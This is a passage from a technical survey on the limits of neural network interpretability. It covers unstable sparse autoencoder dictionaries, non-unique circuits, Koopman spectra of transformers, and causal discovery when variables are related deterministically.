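The two dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their entries by this standard. Dictionaries of 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, shared 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on the small model, each from a different seed, about 35 per cent of the entries in a dictionary appeared in none of the others. That proportion fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

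Some of the unshared entries were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on a test of explanation quality. The closest entry in the other dictionary responded to something unrelated. Entries that activated often were more likely to be shared, so a single training run mainly misses rare features.

The overlap depends heavily on the autoencoder's design. The figures above come from a version that keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients and sets the others to zero. Autoencoders trained with the λ‖s‖₁ penalty shared more entries, and earlier studies of GPT-2 that used this penalty and smaller dictionaries found that over 90 per cent of entries were shared. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

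Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the training objective, which has many local optima where training can stop. This differs from non-identifiability in the strict sense, because one dictionary might be the best by the objective's standard even if training rarely reaches it. The experiment can't exclude this possibility. Perfect agreement between seeds also wouldn't show that a network uses the entries, since every seed could find the same four merged entries in the colour and shape example.

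### Many circuits for one function

Méloux and colleagues tested whether the instability is specific to dictionaries or persists when researchers explain the entire computation and check the explanation causally. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". These have different intermediate variables, so one can ask which of them the network computes.

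They searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they listed every circuit from inputs to output and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each of these, they looked for ways to label the neurons as logic gates consistently with their activations, and found 536 on average, or about 45,500 in total.

Starting from the algorithm, they took two candidate ways to compute XOR and looked for neurons that could represent each intermediate variable. They tested these neurons with interchange interventions, which run the network on one input, replace part of its activation with the value from another input, and check that the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap. Both algorithms passed with perfect scores, in 159 places altogether.

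As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training the network on several gates at once reduced the number of circuits, up to about four gates. The sparsest explanation wasn't unique either, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm.

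Two binary inputs have only four combinations. An intermediate variable only specifies which of these count as 1, so many neurons will match some variable by accident. Richer tasks should exclude more of these accidental matches, which is consistent with the drop with additional gates, but they may not exclude them all. Méloux and colleagues ran the search on the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, using activations from real images, and still found 3,209 valid circuits.

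Whether an explanation of a network needs to be unique depends on its purpose. If it is only a tool for predicting and controlling the network, having several equally good explanations does no harm. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. But a researcher who wants to know which route a network takes to its answer can't accept two explanations that describe different routes.

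### Alignment maps that fit anything

In the XOR search, each variable had to correspond to a set of neurons. Most current work allows variables to lie along other directions and finds them with an alignment map φ, an invertible function that turns a layer's activation into new coordinates, some of which represent the algorithm's variables. A researcher swaps the coordinates and then uses φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into an activation. In the dice example, the map from (T, L) to (u, v) was an alignment map.

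Most researchers use linear maps, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, point out that the definition of causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, doesn't require them. They prove that unrestricted maps can perfectly align any network with any algorithm for the task under fairly weak conditions, including that different inputs produce different activations and that a layer's activations can lead to every possible output.

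The argument, in outline, is that if every input has its own activation, the activation works as a label for the input. A sufficiently complicated φ can use that label to identify the input, carry out the algorithm's calculation itself, and return an activation that leads to the required output. The network then supplies little more than labels and outputs.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on Pythia models with a task about indirect objects. For example, a model should complete "Anna and Tom came in, and Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". With nonlinear maps, both randomly initialised models and the smallest trained models matched the algorithm on 100 per cent of interchange interventions, though neither group can do the task.

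Still, the longer a model had trained, the simpler the map that achieved a perfect score. This suggests judging an alignment by its complexity as well as its accuracy, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade one against the other. The general result doesn't hold if maps must be linear, but linear maps miss anything that a network encodes nonlinearly. They can also give a wrong answer. The map from (T, L) to (u, v) is linear, and it makes a spot counter look like an adder.

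### A spectrum in place of features

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, look for something in a network that stays the same however a researcher describes the activations. They treat a transformer as a dynamical system in which depth plays the role of time. Take one token's position in a text, and let h be the residual stream there before a layer and h′ the residual stream after it. The layer first adds u, which its attention step gathers from other positions in the text, and then adds the result of its feedforward step m:

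h′ = h + u + m(h + u)

The step m is nonlinear, which makes h′ hard to analyse directly. Dhor and Chen instead follow a list of measurements of h. Leave u aside for a moment and suppose that h consists of two numbers, p and q, which a layer updates by

p′ = ap and q′ = bq + cp²

The second rule is nonlinear. But the new value of p² is a²p², so if we follow the three measurements p, q and p², each new measurement is a weighted sum of the old ones. The weights form a matrix K with rows (a, 0, 0), (0, b, c) and (0, 0, a²). The Koopman operator takes any measurement of the state to the same measurement one step later, and it is always linear. A finite matrix can represent it exactly if the list of measurements is closed, which means the next value of each measurement is a weighted sum of the current ones.

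With the attention input included, the model becomes

Ψ(h′) = KΨ(h) + Bu

where Ψ(h) is the list of measurements. The Koopman spectrum is the set of eigenvalues of K. An eigenvalue is a factor by which a step multiplies some combination of the measurements, and in the example the eigenvalues are a, b and a².

Suppose another researcher uses the coordinates TΨ, where T is an invertible matrix that may mix all the measurements. The step matrix is then TKT⁻¹. If Kv = λv, then TKT⁻¹(Tv) = λTv, so the eigenvalues are the same. Linear identifiability determines latent causes only up to an unknown invertible linear map, and such a map leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. The eigenvalues do depend on the choice of measurements as well as on the network. In the example, adding p³ to the list would add the eigenvalue a³.

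Dhor and Chen prove that, under their assumptions, the error in eigenvalues estimated from M samples shrinks like M^(−1/2), and that no method can improve on this rate. Nobody knows the true eigenvalues for a real transformer, so Dhor and Chen split their samples into two halves from different documents, estimated the spectrum from each, and measured the largest difference between matched eigenvalues. This difference shrank with more data in all three models they tested, but at the predicted rate only in the largest model, Qwen3-8B-Base, where the exponent was −0.506. With an exponent of −0.5, four times as much data halves the difference, whereas with GPT-2 small's −0.286 it removes only about a third. Even for Qwen3-8B-Base, the median difference shrank more slowly than the largest difference, with an exponent of −0.338.

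### Why the spectrum can't be read

In the small example, the eigenvalues a, b and a² don't include c, the weight that makes q depend on p². A network with c = 0, in which p never affects q, therefore has the same spectrum. Dhor and Chen's conclusion that models with equal spectra are indistinguishable under single interventions holds only if one may redefine the measurements as needed. If the definitions of p and q are fixed, changing p affects q only in the network where c is nonzero, which is the kind of fact interpretability researchers want to learn.

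Each eigenvalue has an eigenvector, called a Koopman mode, which might be readable even if the eigenvalue isn't. Dhor and Chen tested these modes on GPT-2 small, where earlier work had located a circuit for the indirect-object task. Removing the eight modes most relevant to the task at one layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 25 per cent. Removing eight principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, reduced it by 60 per cent, while removing random directions never reduced it by more than 7 per cent. The modes didn't match the known parts of the circuit much better than chance. When Dhor and Chen selected the 16 most relevant modes from separate samples, the selections agreed poorly, with a median score of 0.29.

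They also prove that modes and principal components can't coincide unless the modes are perpendicular to one another. The condition number measures how far the modes are from perpendicular. It would be 1 for perpendicular modes, and it ranged from 38 to 495 in the three models. The theorem doesn't establish which set of directions is more useful. Principal components did better than modes in the test of behaviour at a single layer, but their advantage in predicting later activations almost disappeared after about eight layers.

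Dhor and Chen argue that sparse autoencoders are unstable for a related reason, which is that the training objective doesn't require a closed set of measurements. When they added a penalty for failing to be closed, the spectrum became 41 per cent more consistent between samples, but the dictionary entries became less consistent between seeds, with their average similarity falling from 0.526 to 0.428. So the penalty doesn't solve the problem that Paulo and Belrose found. The theoretical argument is also weaker than it may appear, because although closure guarantees a stable spectrum, a dictionary that isn't closed could still be unique for some other reason.

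### Whether a transformer meets the assumptions

The theorem needs a closed list of measurements, an attention input that is uncorrelated with the measurements, and enough variation in that input. Dhor and Chen measured how far the three models depart from the first two:

| Measurement | Value in theory | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convergence exponent | −0.5 | −0.286 | −0.329 | −0.506 |
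| Relative error in predicting the next layer's measurements | 0 | 0.301 | 0.177 | 0.154 |
| Strongest correlation between the measurements and the attention input | 0 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Shift in the spectrum after removing that dependence, as a multiple of sampling error | near 1 or below | 6.8 | 9.1 | 5.2 |

The prediction errors show that the measurements aren't closed, which biases the eigenvalues. More data won't remove this bias, and the convergence test can't detect it because two halves of a sample can agree closely on the same wrong values.

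Variation in the attention input is also limited. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the input has 4,096 dimensions, but its variation is as concentrated as if it were spread evenly over about 11 directions. Dhor and Chen kept only the 64 strongest directions in their fits.

The analogy between depth and time is loose, since every layer of a transformer has its own weights. Dhor and Chen therefore estimate a separate matrix for each layer, and the spectra of neighbouring layers differ by 3 to 12 times the sampling error. The analogy does fit the growth of the residual stream well. The stream's length increases with depth, and when Dhor and Chen added the logarithm of this length to the measurements, an eigenvalue close to the separately measured growth rate appeared in every model (1.137 against 1.111 in GPT-2 small).

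The bias can distort comparisons between models. Dhor and Chen proposed calling two networks different if their spectra differed by more than the sampling error. Under this rule, all 36 comparisons between different families of models showed a difference, but so did all nine comparisons between Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. They attribute this to the rule, which allows for sampling error but not for the mismatch between lists of measurements fitted separately to each model. Pairs that differed only by seed did tend to have closer spectra, so the distances carry some information.

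The hardest assumption to defend is that the attention input, u, is exogenous noise in the equation for Ψ(h′). Most of its variation does look exogenous from a single position in the text, where the measurements explain only 8 to 22 per cent of it. But a few directions of u are almost entirely predictable from those measurements. Removing the predictable part shifts the spectrum by several times the sampling error, and Dhor and Chen leave open which spectrum is right. The network computes the remainder from the residual stream at the other positions, so it isn't random either, and a researcher who followed every position at once would have no external input left.

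## What fails when relations between variables are deterministic

Inside a network running on a fixed input, nothing is random, and every layer is an exact function of the layer before it. Exact relations cause problems for a common way of inferring causes from data, which is to look for pairs of variables that become independent once we know the values of others. If some variables fully determine another, then once we know their values, it has only one possible value and is therefore independent of everything, including its own effects.

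### Reading independences from a graph

D-separation is the rule for working out which independences a causal graph implies. Verma and Pearl's *Causal Networks* (2013, first presented in 1988) defines it in terms of paths, which may follow arrows forwards or backwards. Suppose we know the values of a set of variables C. C blocks a path if the path runs through a variable in C where two arrowheads don't meet. C also blocks a path if two arrowheads do meet at a variable on it, as at B in A → B ← D, and C contains neither that variable nor any of its descendants. C d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them.

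Where two arrowheads meet at a variable, conditioning on that variable opens the path instead of blocking it. The numbers on the two dice are independent, but if we know that they total 7, a 3 on the left die means a 4 on the right.

Under the Markov condition, every d-separation in the graph implies an independence in the data. Faithfulness is the converse: every independence in the data comes from a d-separation. In *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020) single out one part of faithfulness, called adjacency faithfulness. It requires two variables joined by an arrow to remain dependent whatever other variables we condition on.

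The PC algorithm, a standard method for learning causal graphs from data, relies on adjacency faithfulness. It starts with a line between every pair of variables. It deletes the line between two variables whenever it finds them independent, either outright or given some of their neighbours. It then works out the direction of some remaining lines from the pattern of deletions.

### An exact step in a chain

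Let X be the number on a die, Y whether that number is even, and Z a report of Y that is wrong one time in ten. The graph is X → Y → Z, with Y = f(X). If we know that X is 4, we also know Y, and Z varies only because the report is randomly wrong some of the time. So Y and Z are independent given X even though Y directly causes Z, which violates adjacency faithfulness.

The PC algorithm correctly deletes the line between X and Z, because they are independent given Y. It also deletes the line between Y and Z, because they are independent given X. Only the line between X and Y remains, which leaves Z unconnected. The resulting graph implies that the report is independent of the die, although the two are clearly dependent in the data.

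No graph over these three variables has exactly the right independences, so a better algorithm would not have helped. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) explains that d-separation always obeys the intersection rule: if Y d-separates X from Z, and X d-separates Y from Z, then Z is d-separated from X and Y together. The die's independences match both premises but not the conclusion. Verma and Pearl note that probabilities obey the rule when every combination of values has a positive probability. A deterministic relation gives some combinations zero probability, such as a roll that is both 4 and odd.

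Faithfulness can also fail by coincidence, as with the good thermostat, but there any small change in either of the cancelling effects would reveal the connection. In the die example, no change to f would reveal the connection, because any function of X is constant once we know X.

### Successive layers of a network

A network computes layer h₁ from its input x, and the next layer h₂ from h₁. Both steps are now deterministic, so given x, both layers are constant and hence independent. The PC algorithm therefore deletes the line between them, as it did for the die and the report.

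If the layers lose no information about the inputs in the dataset, the result is worse. Each of x, h₁ and h₂ then determines the other two, so every pair is independent given the third. The algorithm deletes two of the three lines and stops, because the last pair no longer has a neighbour to condition on. Which line remains depends on the order of the tests.

The same problem occurs with individual neurons. Suppose one layer computes p, q and their sum, and a neuron r in the next layer takes only the sum as input. Given the sum, r is constant, so the algorithm deletes the lines from r to p and q. Given p and q, the sum is constant, so the algorithm also deletes the line from the sum to r, leaving r with no causes.

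Treating a whole layer as a single variable avoids exact relations within it. Ninad, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation*, recommend this approach for climate data, where a researcher might ask whether Pacific sea temperatures influence Atlantic air pressure. Treating each grid point as its own variable can fail because neighbouring points may be almost exact functions of one another. Averaging over each region first can also fail, since the average may leave out the part of the temperature pattern that has the effect. In a network, treating each layer as one variable prevents false deletions within layers but not between them. If h₁ is instead summarised by a few features, and h₂ uses anything those features leave out, x and h₂ stay dependent given the features, and an algorithm would draw a direct line from x to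 h₂ that the network doesn't have.

These results assume perfect tests. In a real dataset most inputs occur only once, so a test of whether h₁ and h₂ are independent given x has to compare similar inputs instead of identical ones. The result then depends on how similar the inputs must be, and a test with too loose a standard may keep the correct line for the wrong reason.

### Two latent variables that look like one

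Methods for latent hierarchies often use covariances instead of conditional independences, but they too need noise between one hidden variable and the next. Take two hidden variables and four measurements:

L₂ = bL₁ + e

X₁ = L₁ + u₁, X₂ = L₁ + u₂, X₃ = L₂ + u₃, X₄ = L₂ + u₄

All the noise terms are independent of one another and of L₁. Write s₁₂ for the covariance of X₁ and X₂, and so on. The measurement errors u drop out again, which leaves

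s₁₂ = Var(L₁)

s₃₄ = Var(L₂) = b²Var(L₁) + Var(e)

s₁₃ = s₂₄ = bVar(L₁)

and therefore

s₁₂s₃₄ − s₁₃s₂₄ = Var(L₁)[b²Var(L₁) + Var(e)] − b²Var(L₁)² = Var(L₁)Var(e)

This difference is the determinant of the matrix of covariances between the pair X₁, X₄ and the pair X₂, X₃. If one hidden variable accounted for all four measurements, the matrix would have rank one, so its determinant would be zero.

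When L₂ = bL₁ + e, with Var(L₁) = 1, b = 0.8 and Var(e) = 0.36, the variance of L₂ is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The covariance matrix of L₁ and L₂ has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), and its determinant is 0.36, so a rank test with enough data finds two hidden variables. If e is zero instead, the variance of L₂ falls to 0.64, the rows become (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.64), and the determinant is zero, so the test finds only one hidden variable.

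No other test on the same measurements would do better. When L₂ = 0.8L₁ exactly, X₃ = 0.8L₁ + u₃ and X₄ = 0.8L₁ + u₄, so a model with L₁ as its only latent variable gives the measurements the same joint distribution. The errors in the four measurements don't help, because distinguishing L₁ from L₂ requires noise in the relation between them.

A small amount of noise helps in principle, but detecting the difference it makes can require a lot of data. If Var(e) is 0.01, the determinant is 0.01, 36 times smaller than before. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the difference takes roughly 1,300 times as many observations.

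### Variation that isn't noise

One might object that activations vary a great deal from input to input, that a later layer is hardly ever a constant multiple of an earlier one, and that this variation might serve the same purpose as e. The simplest nonlinear unit shows to what extent this is true.

Let x have a standard normal distribution, and let h = ReLU(x), which can also be written as h = (x + |x|)/2. The covariance of x and h is 1/2, so the best linear prediction of h is x/2 + 0.399, where 0.399 is the average of h. The residual is

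r = h − x/2 − 0.399 = |x|/2 − 0.399

The term r has variance (1 − 2/π)/4, or about 0.091. It is uncorrelated with x, because |x| is the same for x and −x. In these respects it resembles the noise term e.

If we use x and h as L₁ and L₂ in the covariance example, the variance of h is 0.341 and the determinant is 0.341 − 0.25 = 0.091, which is the variance of the residual. The rank test therefore counts two hidden variables. So the objection is right that the test can count two deterministically related variables separately when their relation is nonlinear, whereas it would count them as one if the relation were linear.

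But r isn't independent of x, because r is 0.601 whenever x is 2 or −2. *Inferring deterministic causal relations* (Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) stresses this difference between being uncorrelated and being independent when discussing noisy cause-and-effect pairs. A model with uncorrelated noise always exists, so finding one is no evidence of which variable is the cause, but finding independent noise is.

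Methods that assume independent noise go wrong here in at least two ways. If the layer has a second unit, ReLU(−x), its residual after regression on x is also |x|/2 − 0.399, so the residuals of the two units have a correlation of 1. A linear method would conclude that one unit influences the other, or that both share a hidden cause besides x. In fact, neither unit influences the other, and the supposed hidden cause is |x|, which is a function of x.

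The regression test that works with non-Gaussian noise also cannot determine the direction of the arrow, because it requires the residual to be independent of the regressor in one direction, and here it is independent in neither. Regressing h on x leaves a residual that depends on x, and regressing x on h leaves one that depends on h, since it varies when h is zero and is an exact function of h otherwise.

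A more flexible regression would remove r altogether, because x predicts h perfectly. That would get rid of the false hidden cause but bring back the original problem, that nothing is left to vary once we know x.

### Tracking what the known variables determine

In 1990, Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proposed D-separation (with a capital D), a separation rule for graphs with deterministic relations. Someone who knows the variables in a conditioning set C also knows everything that follows from them. To include what follows, one starts with C, adds any deterministic variable whose parents are all in the set, and repeats until there is nothing left to add. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, proves that D-separation given C is the same as ordinary d-separation given this enlarged set.

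For the die, knowing X adds Y to the set. Y is then known, so no open path leads from it to Z, and the rule correctly gives that Y and Z are independent given X. Shachter (2013), in *A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence*, reaches the same answer by redrawing the graph. If a deterministic variable isn't in C, Shachter replaces each arrow leaving it with arrows from its parents. The arrow from Y to Z becomes an arrow from X to Z, which puts X between Y and Z.

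D-separation follows exact relations only from parents to children. Suppose we know the total of two dice and the number on the left one. The number on the right one is then certain, but the rule doesn't count it as determined because the total and the left die aren't its parents. If someone gives an unreliable report of the right die, the report is independent of the die given the total and the left die, but the rule doesn't show this. Verma and Pearl describe the rule as complete, but only with respect to the independences and exact relations used to build the graph. Those don't include the fact that subtracting the left die from the total gives the right die. This gap matters for neural networks because a later layer often contains enough information to reconstruct an earlier one.

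The rule also requires a graph and a list of which variables are deterministic. Someone who has only data must infer both, and different graphs can imply the same independences. Suppose h₂ might be computed from h₁ or directly from x. If h₁ discards something that h₂ depends on, the data rule out computation from h₁, because h₂ still varies when h₁ is fixed. If h₁ retains everything relevant to h₂, both graphs fit the data equally well.

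### Keeping both candidates

A more cautious algorithm could detect the problem and keep the lines. *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang, 2012) divided faithfulness into a part about which variables are adjacent and a part about the direction of arrows, and pointed out that data can test the second part if the first is true. Determinism breaks the first part. *Conservative independence-based causal structure learning in absence of adjacency faithfulness* (Lemeire, Meganck and colleagues, 2013) extended the approach to this case.

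X and Y are information equivalent with respect to Z if each is informative about Z but adds nothing once the other is known. The number on the die and its parity are information equivalent with respect to the report, even though the number carries more information overall. An algorithm that detects information equivalence can keep the lines from X to Z and from Y to Z as alternatives instead of deleting both.

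This avoids a false conclusion but leaves the question open. In a network with forty layers, every layer determines the output, so all forty are information equivalent with respect to it. The algorithm could establish only that the output comes from at least one of them.

A preference for simple relations might break the tie, but it can select the wrong variable. It would often select the last layer, whose relation to the output is usually linear. But suppose one layer computes Y = X³ and a noisy later stage computes Z = ∛Y + noise. Then Z = X + noise, so the simplest relation is between Z and X, even though the network computes Z from Y.

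Background knowledge is more dependable. In *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts*, Günther, Ninad and Runge (2023) combine river-flow records from several catchments and include each catchment's altitude and a label identifying each record's catchment. The label determines the altitude, so conditioning on the label would hide any effect of altitude. Because the researchers know beforehand which variable determines the other, their algorithm can look first for effects of altitude and only then for effects of the label that altitude doesn't explain.

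### Linear models with fewer sources

Standard linear models give each variable a random source of its own. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (Yang, Ghassami and colleagues, 2021) drops this requirement. In its model, each variable is a weighted sum of earlier variables and independent sources, and several variables may share a source. The model requires only that when one variable directly causes another, the effect contains at least one source that the cause lacks.

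The total of two dice meets this condition. The two numbers determine it exactly, but it contains randomness from each die that is absent from the other. The relation L₂ = 0.8L₁ doesn't meet the condition. Yang and colleagues add that if a linear model has only two variables and one determines the other, observations can't show which is the cause.

Their method first estimates how much of each source every variable contains. This is the independent component analysis problem again, so it usually needs non-Gaussian sources. A variable is a possible parent of another if its sources are a proper subset of the other's. More than one structure can still fit the same data. Suppose x₁ = s₁, x₂ = s₂ and x₃ = s₁ + s₂. Either x₁ and x₂ cause x₃, or x₃ receives both sources directly and the other two variables have no effect on it. Yang and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for the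 whole structure to be unique, which exclude such cases. They also assume a form of faithfulness, under which a source that reaches a cause never cancels out in its effect.

A feature in a network can satisfy the condition about new sources if it merges several earlier features, but not if it only rescales one. A whole layer never satisfies it, because everything random in h₂ was already in h₁. The model is also linear, so it can't represent a ReLU.

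### Direction from the shape of a function

Daniušis and colleagues consider two variables related by Y = f(X), with no noise and an invertible f, a case in which most other methods fail. They assume that the distribution of a cause is set independently of the mechanism that turns it into an effect. If so, the values where X is common should have no special relation to the values where f is steep.

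Let X be uniform between 0 and 1, and let Y = X². Squaring pushes numbers below 1 towards zero, so small values of Y are common, and the density of Y is 1/(2√y). Suppose instead that Y is the cause and X = √Y is the effect. The slope of the square root is also 1/(2√y), so Y would have to be most common where the mechanism is steepest. That would be a strange coincidence if the distribution of Y and the mechanism were chosen separately.

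They turn this into a number. When both variables range from 0 to 1 and the uniform distribution serves as the reference, it is

C = ∫ log|f′(x)| p(x) dx

A negative C means that X is the cause, and a positive C means that Y is. For the squaring example, C is the integral of log(2x) from 0 to 1, which is log 2 − 1, or about −0.31, and in the other direction it is about +0.31. Using a Gaussian reference instead can reverse the sign, though Daniušis and colleagues found this surprisingly rare. They report strong results on real data from several fields and show that the method still works with a little noise.

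The method can't distinguish cause from effect if f is too simple. When f is a straight line from 0 to 1, its slope is 1 everywhere, so C is zero and neither direction looks like a coincidence. A version for vectors can handle linear maps, but it assumes the spread of the inputs is unrelated to the matrix that transforms them.

Training fits a network's weights to the distribution of its inputs, which is a reason to doubt the starting assumption. Suppose a unit learned a function that is steep where inputs are common and flat where they are rare. If its slope matched the input density exactly, its output would be uniform. C would then be the integral of p log p, which is positive for any non-uniform input, and the method would identify the output as the cause of the input. Whether real layers come close to this is an empirical question. The method also needs an invertible function between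 spaces of equal dimension, but layers often change the dimension, and a ReLU maps every negative value to zero.

### Factored space models

Garrabrant and colleagues replace the graph instead of repairing its separation rule. Their main example is a list of numbers X = (X₁, …, Xₙ), its mean Y, and a noisy version of the mean, Z = Y + N. X and Z are independent given Y, because the individual numbers add no information about Z once the mean is known. Y and Z are independent given X, because the numbers determine the mean. Without conditioning, Z depends on both X and Y. The die and its parity show the same pattern, which no graph can represent.

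They say that D-separation doesn't cover the example either. On Mooij's account it does, because the mean counts as known once the list is known, and Shachter's redrawing gives the same result. Exact relations that run against the arrows make a better case for a new framework. For example, the value of one die can be recovered from the total and the other die.

A factored space model lists independent sources of randomness, called factors, and treats every other variable as a function of them. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. For two dice and a lamp, the history of the left die's number is the left die alone, the history of the total is both dice, and the history of the photograph is all three. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors.

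Conditioning needs more care because it can make factors depend on each other. If we learn that two coins match, each coin's result determines the other's, so the history of the first coin must include both coins. In general, given an event C, the history of a variable is the smallest set of factors J that determines the variable within C and for which C places no joint restriction on J and the remaining factors. X and Y are structurally independent given Z if their histories are disjoint for every value of Z.

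This resolves the example of the mean. If we know the whole list, the mean is constant and its history is empty, so it shares no factor with Z. If we know only the mean, the list's history consists of factors for X₁ to Xₙ and the history of Z is just N, so they share no factor either. If we know neither, both the list and the mean share factors with Z.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent given a third exactly when they are independent given it for every choice of probabilities for the factors. This excludes independences that hold only for particular probabilities. For example, if two coins are fair, the result of the first is independent of whether the coins match, but this stops being true if the second lands heads 51 per cent of the time. Even when the coins are fair, the two variables are not structurally independent, because their histories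 overlap.

The theorem covers only finite sets of values, so applying it to activations would in practice mean dividing them into discrete levels. A larger obstacle is that data don't determine a unique model, since any distribution has a trivial factored space model with a single factor and may have many others. Garrabrant and colleagues mention neural network interpretability as an application that interests them but don't develop it.

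The order in such a model reflects when the sources determine a value, not when a network calculates it. One variable is structurally before another if its history is contained in the other's. The total of the dice is therefore before the photograph, since the total doesn't depend on the lamp. That is right for the total as a fact about the scene. But a network that counts spots computes the same number after receiving the photograph, and its count has the same history and the same place in the order. More generally, each layer is a function of the one before, so its history can only stay the same or shrink. Structural time therefore puts the network's output before its input, or at best level with it.

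### Editing the computation instead of inferring it

All of these methods are meant to make up for missing experiments. Yang and colleagues call controlled experiments the gold standard and turn to passive data because experiments can be too expensive, impossible or unethical. Experiments on a trained network have none of these problems, since a researcher can overwrite any activation and run the rest of the network. The code also specifies which layer feeds which.

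In the earlier example x → h₁ → h₂, each input in passive data always comes with its own h₁, so conditioning can't separate their effects on h₂. We can separate them by editing h₁. First, we run the network on one photograph but replace h₁ with the value it takes for another. If h₂ changes, it depends on h₁. Then we hold h₁ fixed and change the photograph. If h₂ changes this time, some connection from x to h₂ bypasses h₁. These two tests resolve what the PC algorithm got wrong, and neither requires noise or an assumption about faithfulness.

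Edits also separate the two hidden variables that appeared as one in the covariances. If L₂ = 0.8L₁ exactly and both have known locations in a network, setting L₂ to a new value changes X₃ and X₄ but not X₁ and X₂.

Exact relations may even help when the graph is known but some variables can't be changed or recorded. Chen and Darwiche show in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* that knowing which variables are functions of their parents can make it possible to calculate a causal effect that couldn't otherwise be calculated, even if the functions themselves are unknown. Suppose a hospital's risk grade influences both which treatment patients get and how closely nurses watch them, and the grade is missing from the records. Comparing all treated patients with all untreated ones would be misleading. But if the grade is a fixed function of a recorded blood test, patients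 with the same test result have the same grade. Comparing treated and untreated patients who share a test result therefore avoids the problem, provided there are some of each.

An edit has to specify which relation it replaces. Mooij illustrates this with a bathtub whose inflow and outflow are in balance. One can fix the depth of the water by cutting the tub down so that it overflows, or by sealing a full tub at the chosen height. Only the first changes the flow through the drain, because the two methods override different physical relations. In a feedforward network, each neuron has its own equation, so overwriting a neuron is unambiguous. Overwriting a feature is less clear-cut. In the spot counter that looked like an adder, for example, the effect of changing the left die's number depends on what else stays fixed.

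Access to the computation therefore removes the need to discover arrows between layers or neurons, but it doesn't determine which combinations of neurons to treat as variables. It also doesn't reveal the arrows between causes in the world, since overwriting h doesn't change the dice or the lamp. For learning about those causes, h is only passive data, as x is.

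## Applying latent-variable theorems to network activations

Several research groups have turned to latent-variable theorems to find the variables that a network works with. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, study image generators. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, look for relations between concepts at different positions in a text. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, study the solutions that language models write out step by step. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, compare the activations for pairs of texts. They use similar vocabulary for quite different set-ups:

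| Work | Observed | Latent | What varies at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kong and colleagues, image generators | Images and captions in the theorem, activations in the experiments | Visual concepts at several levels | The details of an image, given its general concepts |
| Song and colleagues | Activations at each token | Concepts active at each token | Whatever other concepts don't predict |
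| Kong and colleagues, reasoning | The text of a problem and its solution | Choices of reasoning steps | Which of several solutions appears |
| Joshi and colleagues, shift autoencoders | Differences between two activations | Changes in concepts | Which concepts change, and by how much |

### Candidates for noise

The most obvious source of randomness is variation in the input. Across many photographs of two dice, the two numbers vary independently, and a layer may retain both. They can then serve as the independent sources that linear ICA needs. Each photograph fixes h, but the theorem depends only on how h is distributed over the dataset. However, variation in the input doesn't add new randomness at each later layer, which theorems about hierarchies need to distinguish one level from the next.

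Text at other positions is a second candidate. Dhor and Chen treated it as external input, but it stops being external once the model includes every position. Activations gain new information more reliably along the text than up the layers, because earlier words don't determine the next one, whether a person wrote it or a chatbot sampled it.

Diffusion models, which generate images, use noise in a more literal sense. They start from random pixels and remove noise in steps. Some samplers, the procedures that run these steps, also add fresh noise between them. A random number generator produces this noise independently of all earlier activations, so it is fully exogenous. It enters only between steps, not between the layers within a step. If the sampler adds no noise, the prompt and the starting pixels determine every activation in the run.

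### The error of a sparse autoencoder

The remaining candidate is the error in h = Ds + error. The input determines h, and a sparse autoencoder computes s from h, so the input also determines the error.

This alone doesn't show that the error behaves differently from noise, because two functions of one photograph can be independent, as the dice are. But nothing in the design makes the error independent of the code, and the sparsity penalty can make them dependent. Suppose that h is a single non-negative number and the dictionary has one direction of length 1. The best code minimises

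(h − s)² + λs

which gives s = h − λ/2 if h is larger than λ/2, and s = 0 otherwise. The error is exactly λ/2 whenever the entry is active, and equals h whenever it isn't. Independent noise would have the same distribution in both cases.

A researcher therefore can't remove this error the way Khemakhem and colleagues remove independent measurement error. Unlike measurement error, it can also affect the network's later computation, because later layers receive all of h, including whatever the dictionary missed. If the dictionary has no entry for a feature, the feature ends up in the error, and the network can still use it.

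### Concepts as functions of their parts

In most latent hierarchies, general causes produce particular ones. Kong and colleagues reverse the arrows for images. A bicycle exists because wheels, a frame and handlebars stand in the right arrangement, so they define the concept as a function of its parts:

Z_l = g_l(Z_{l+1})

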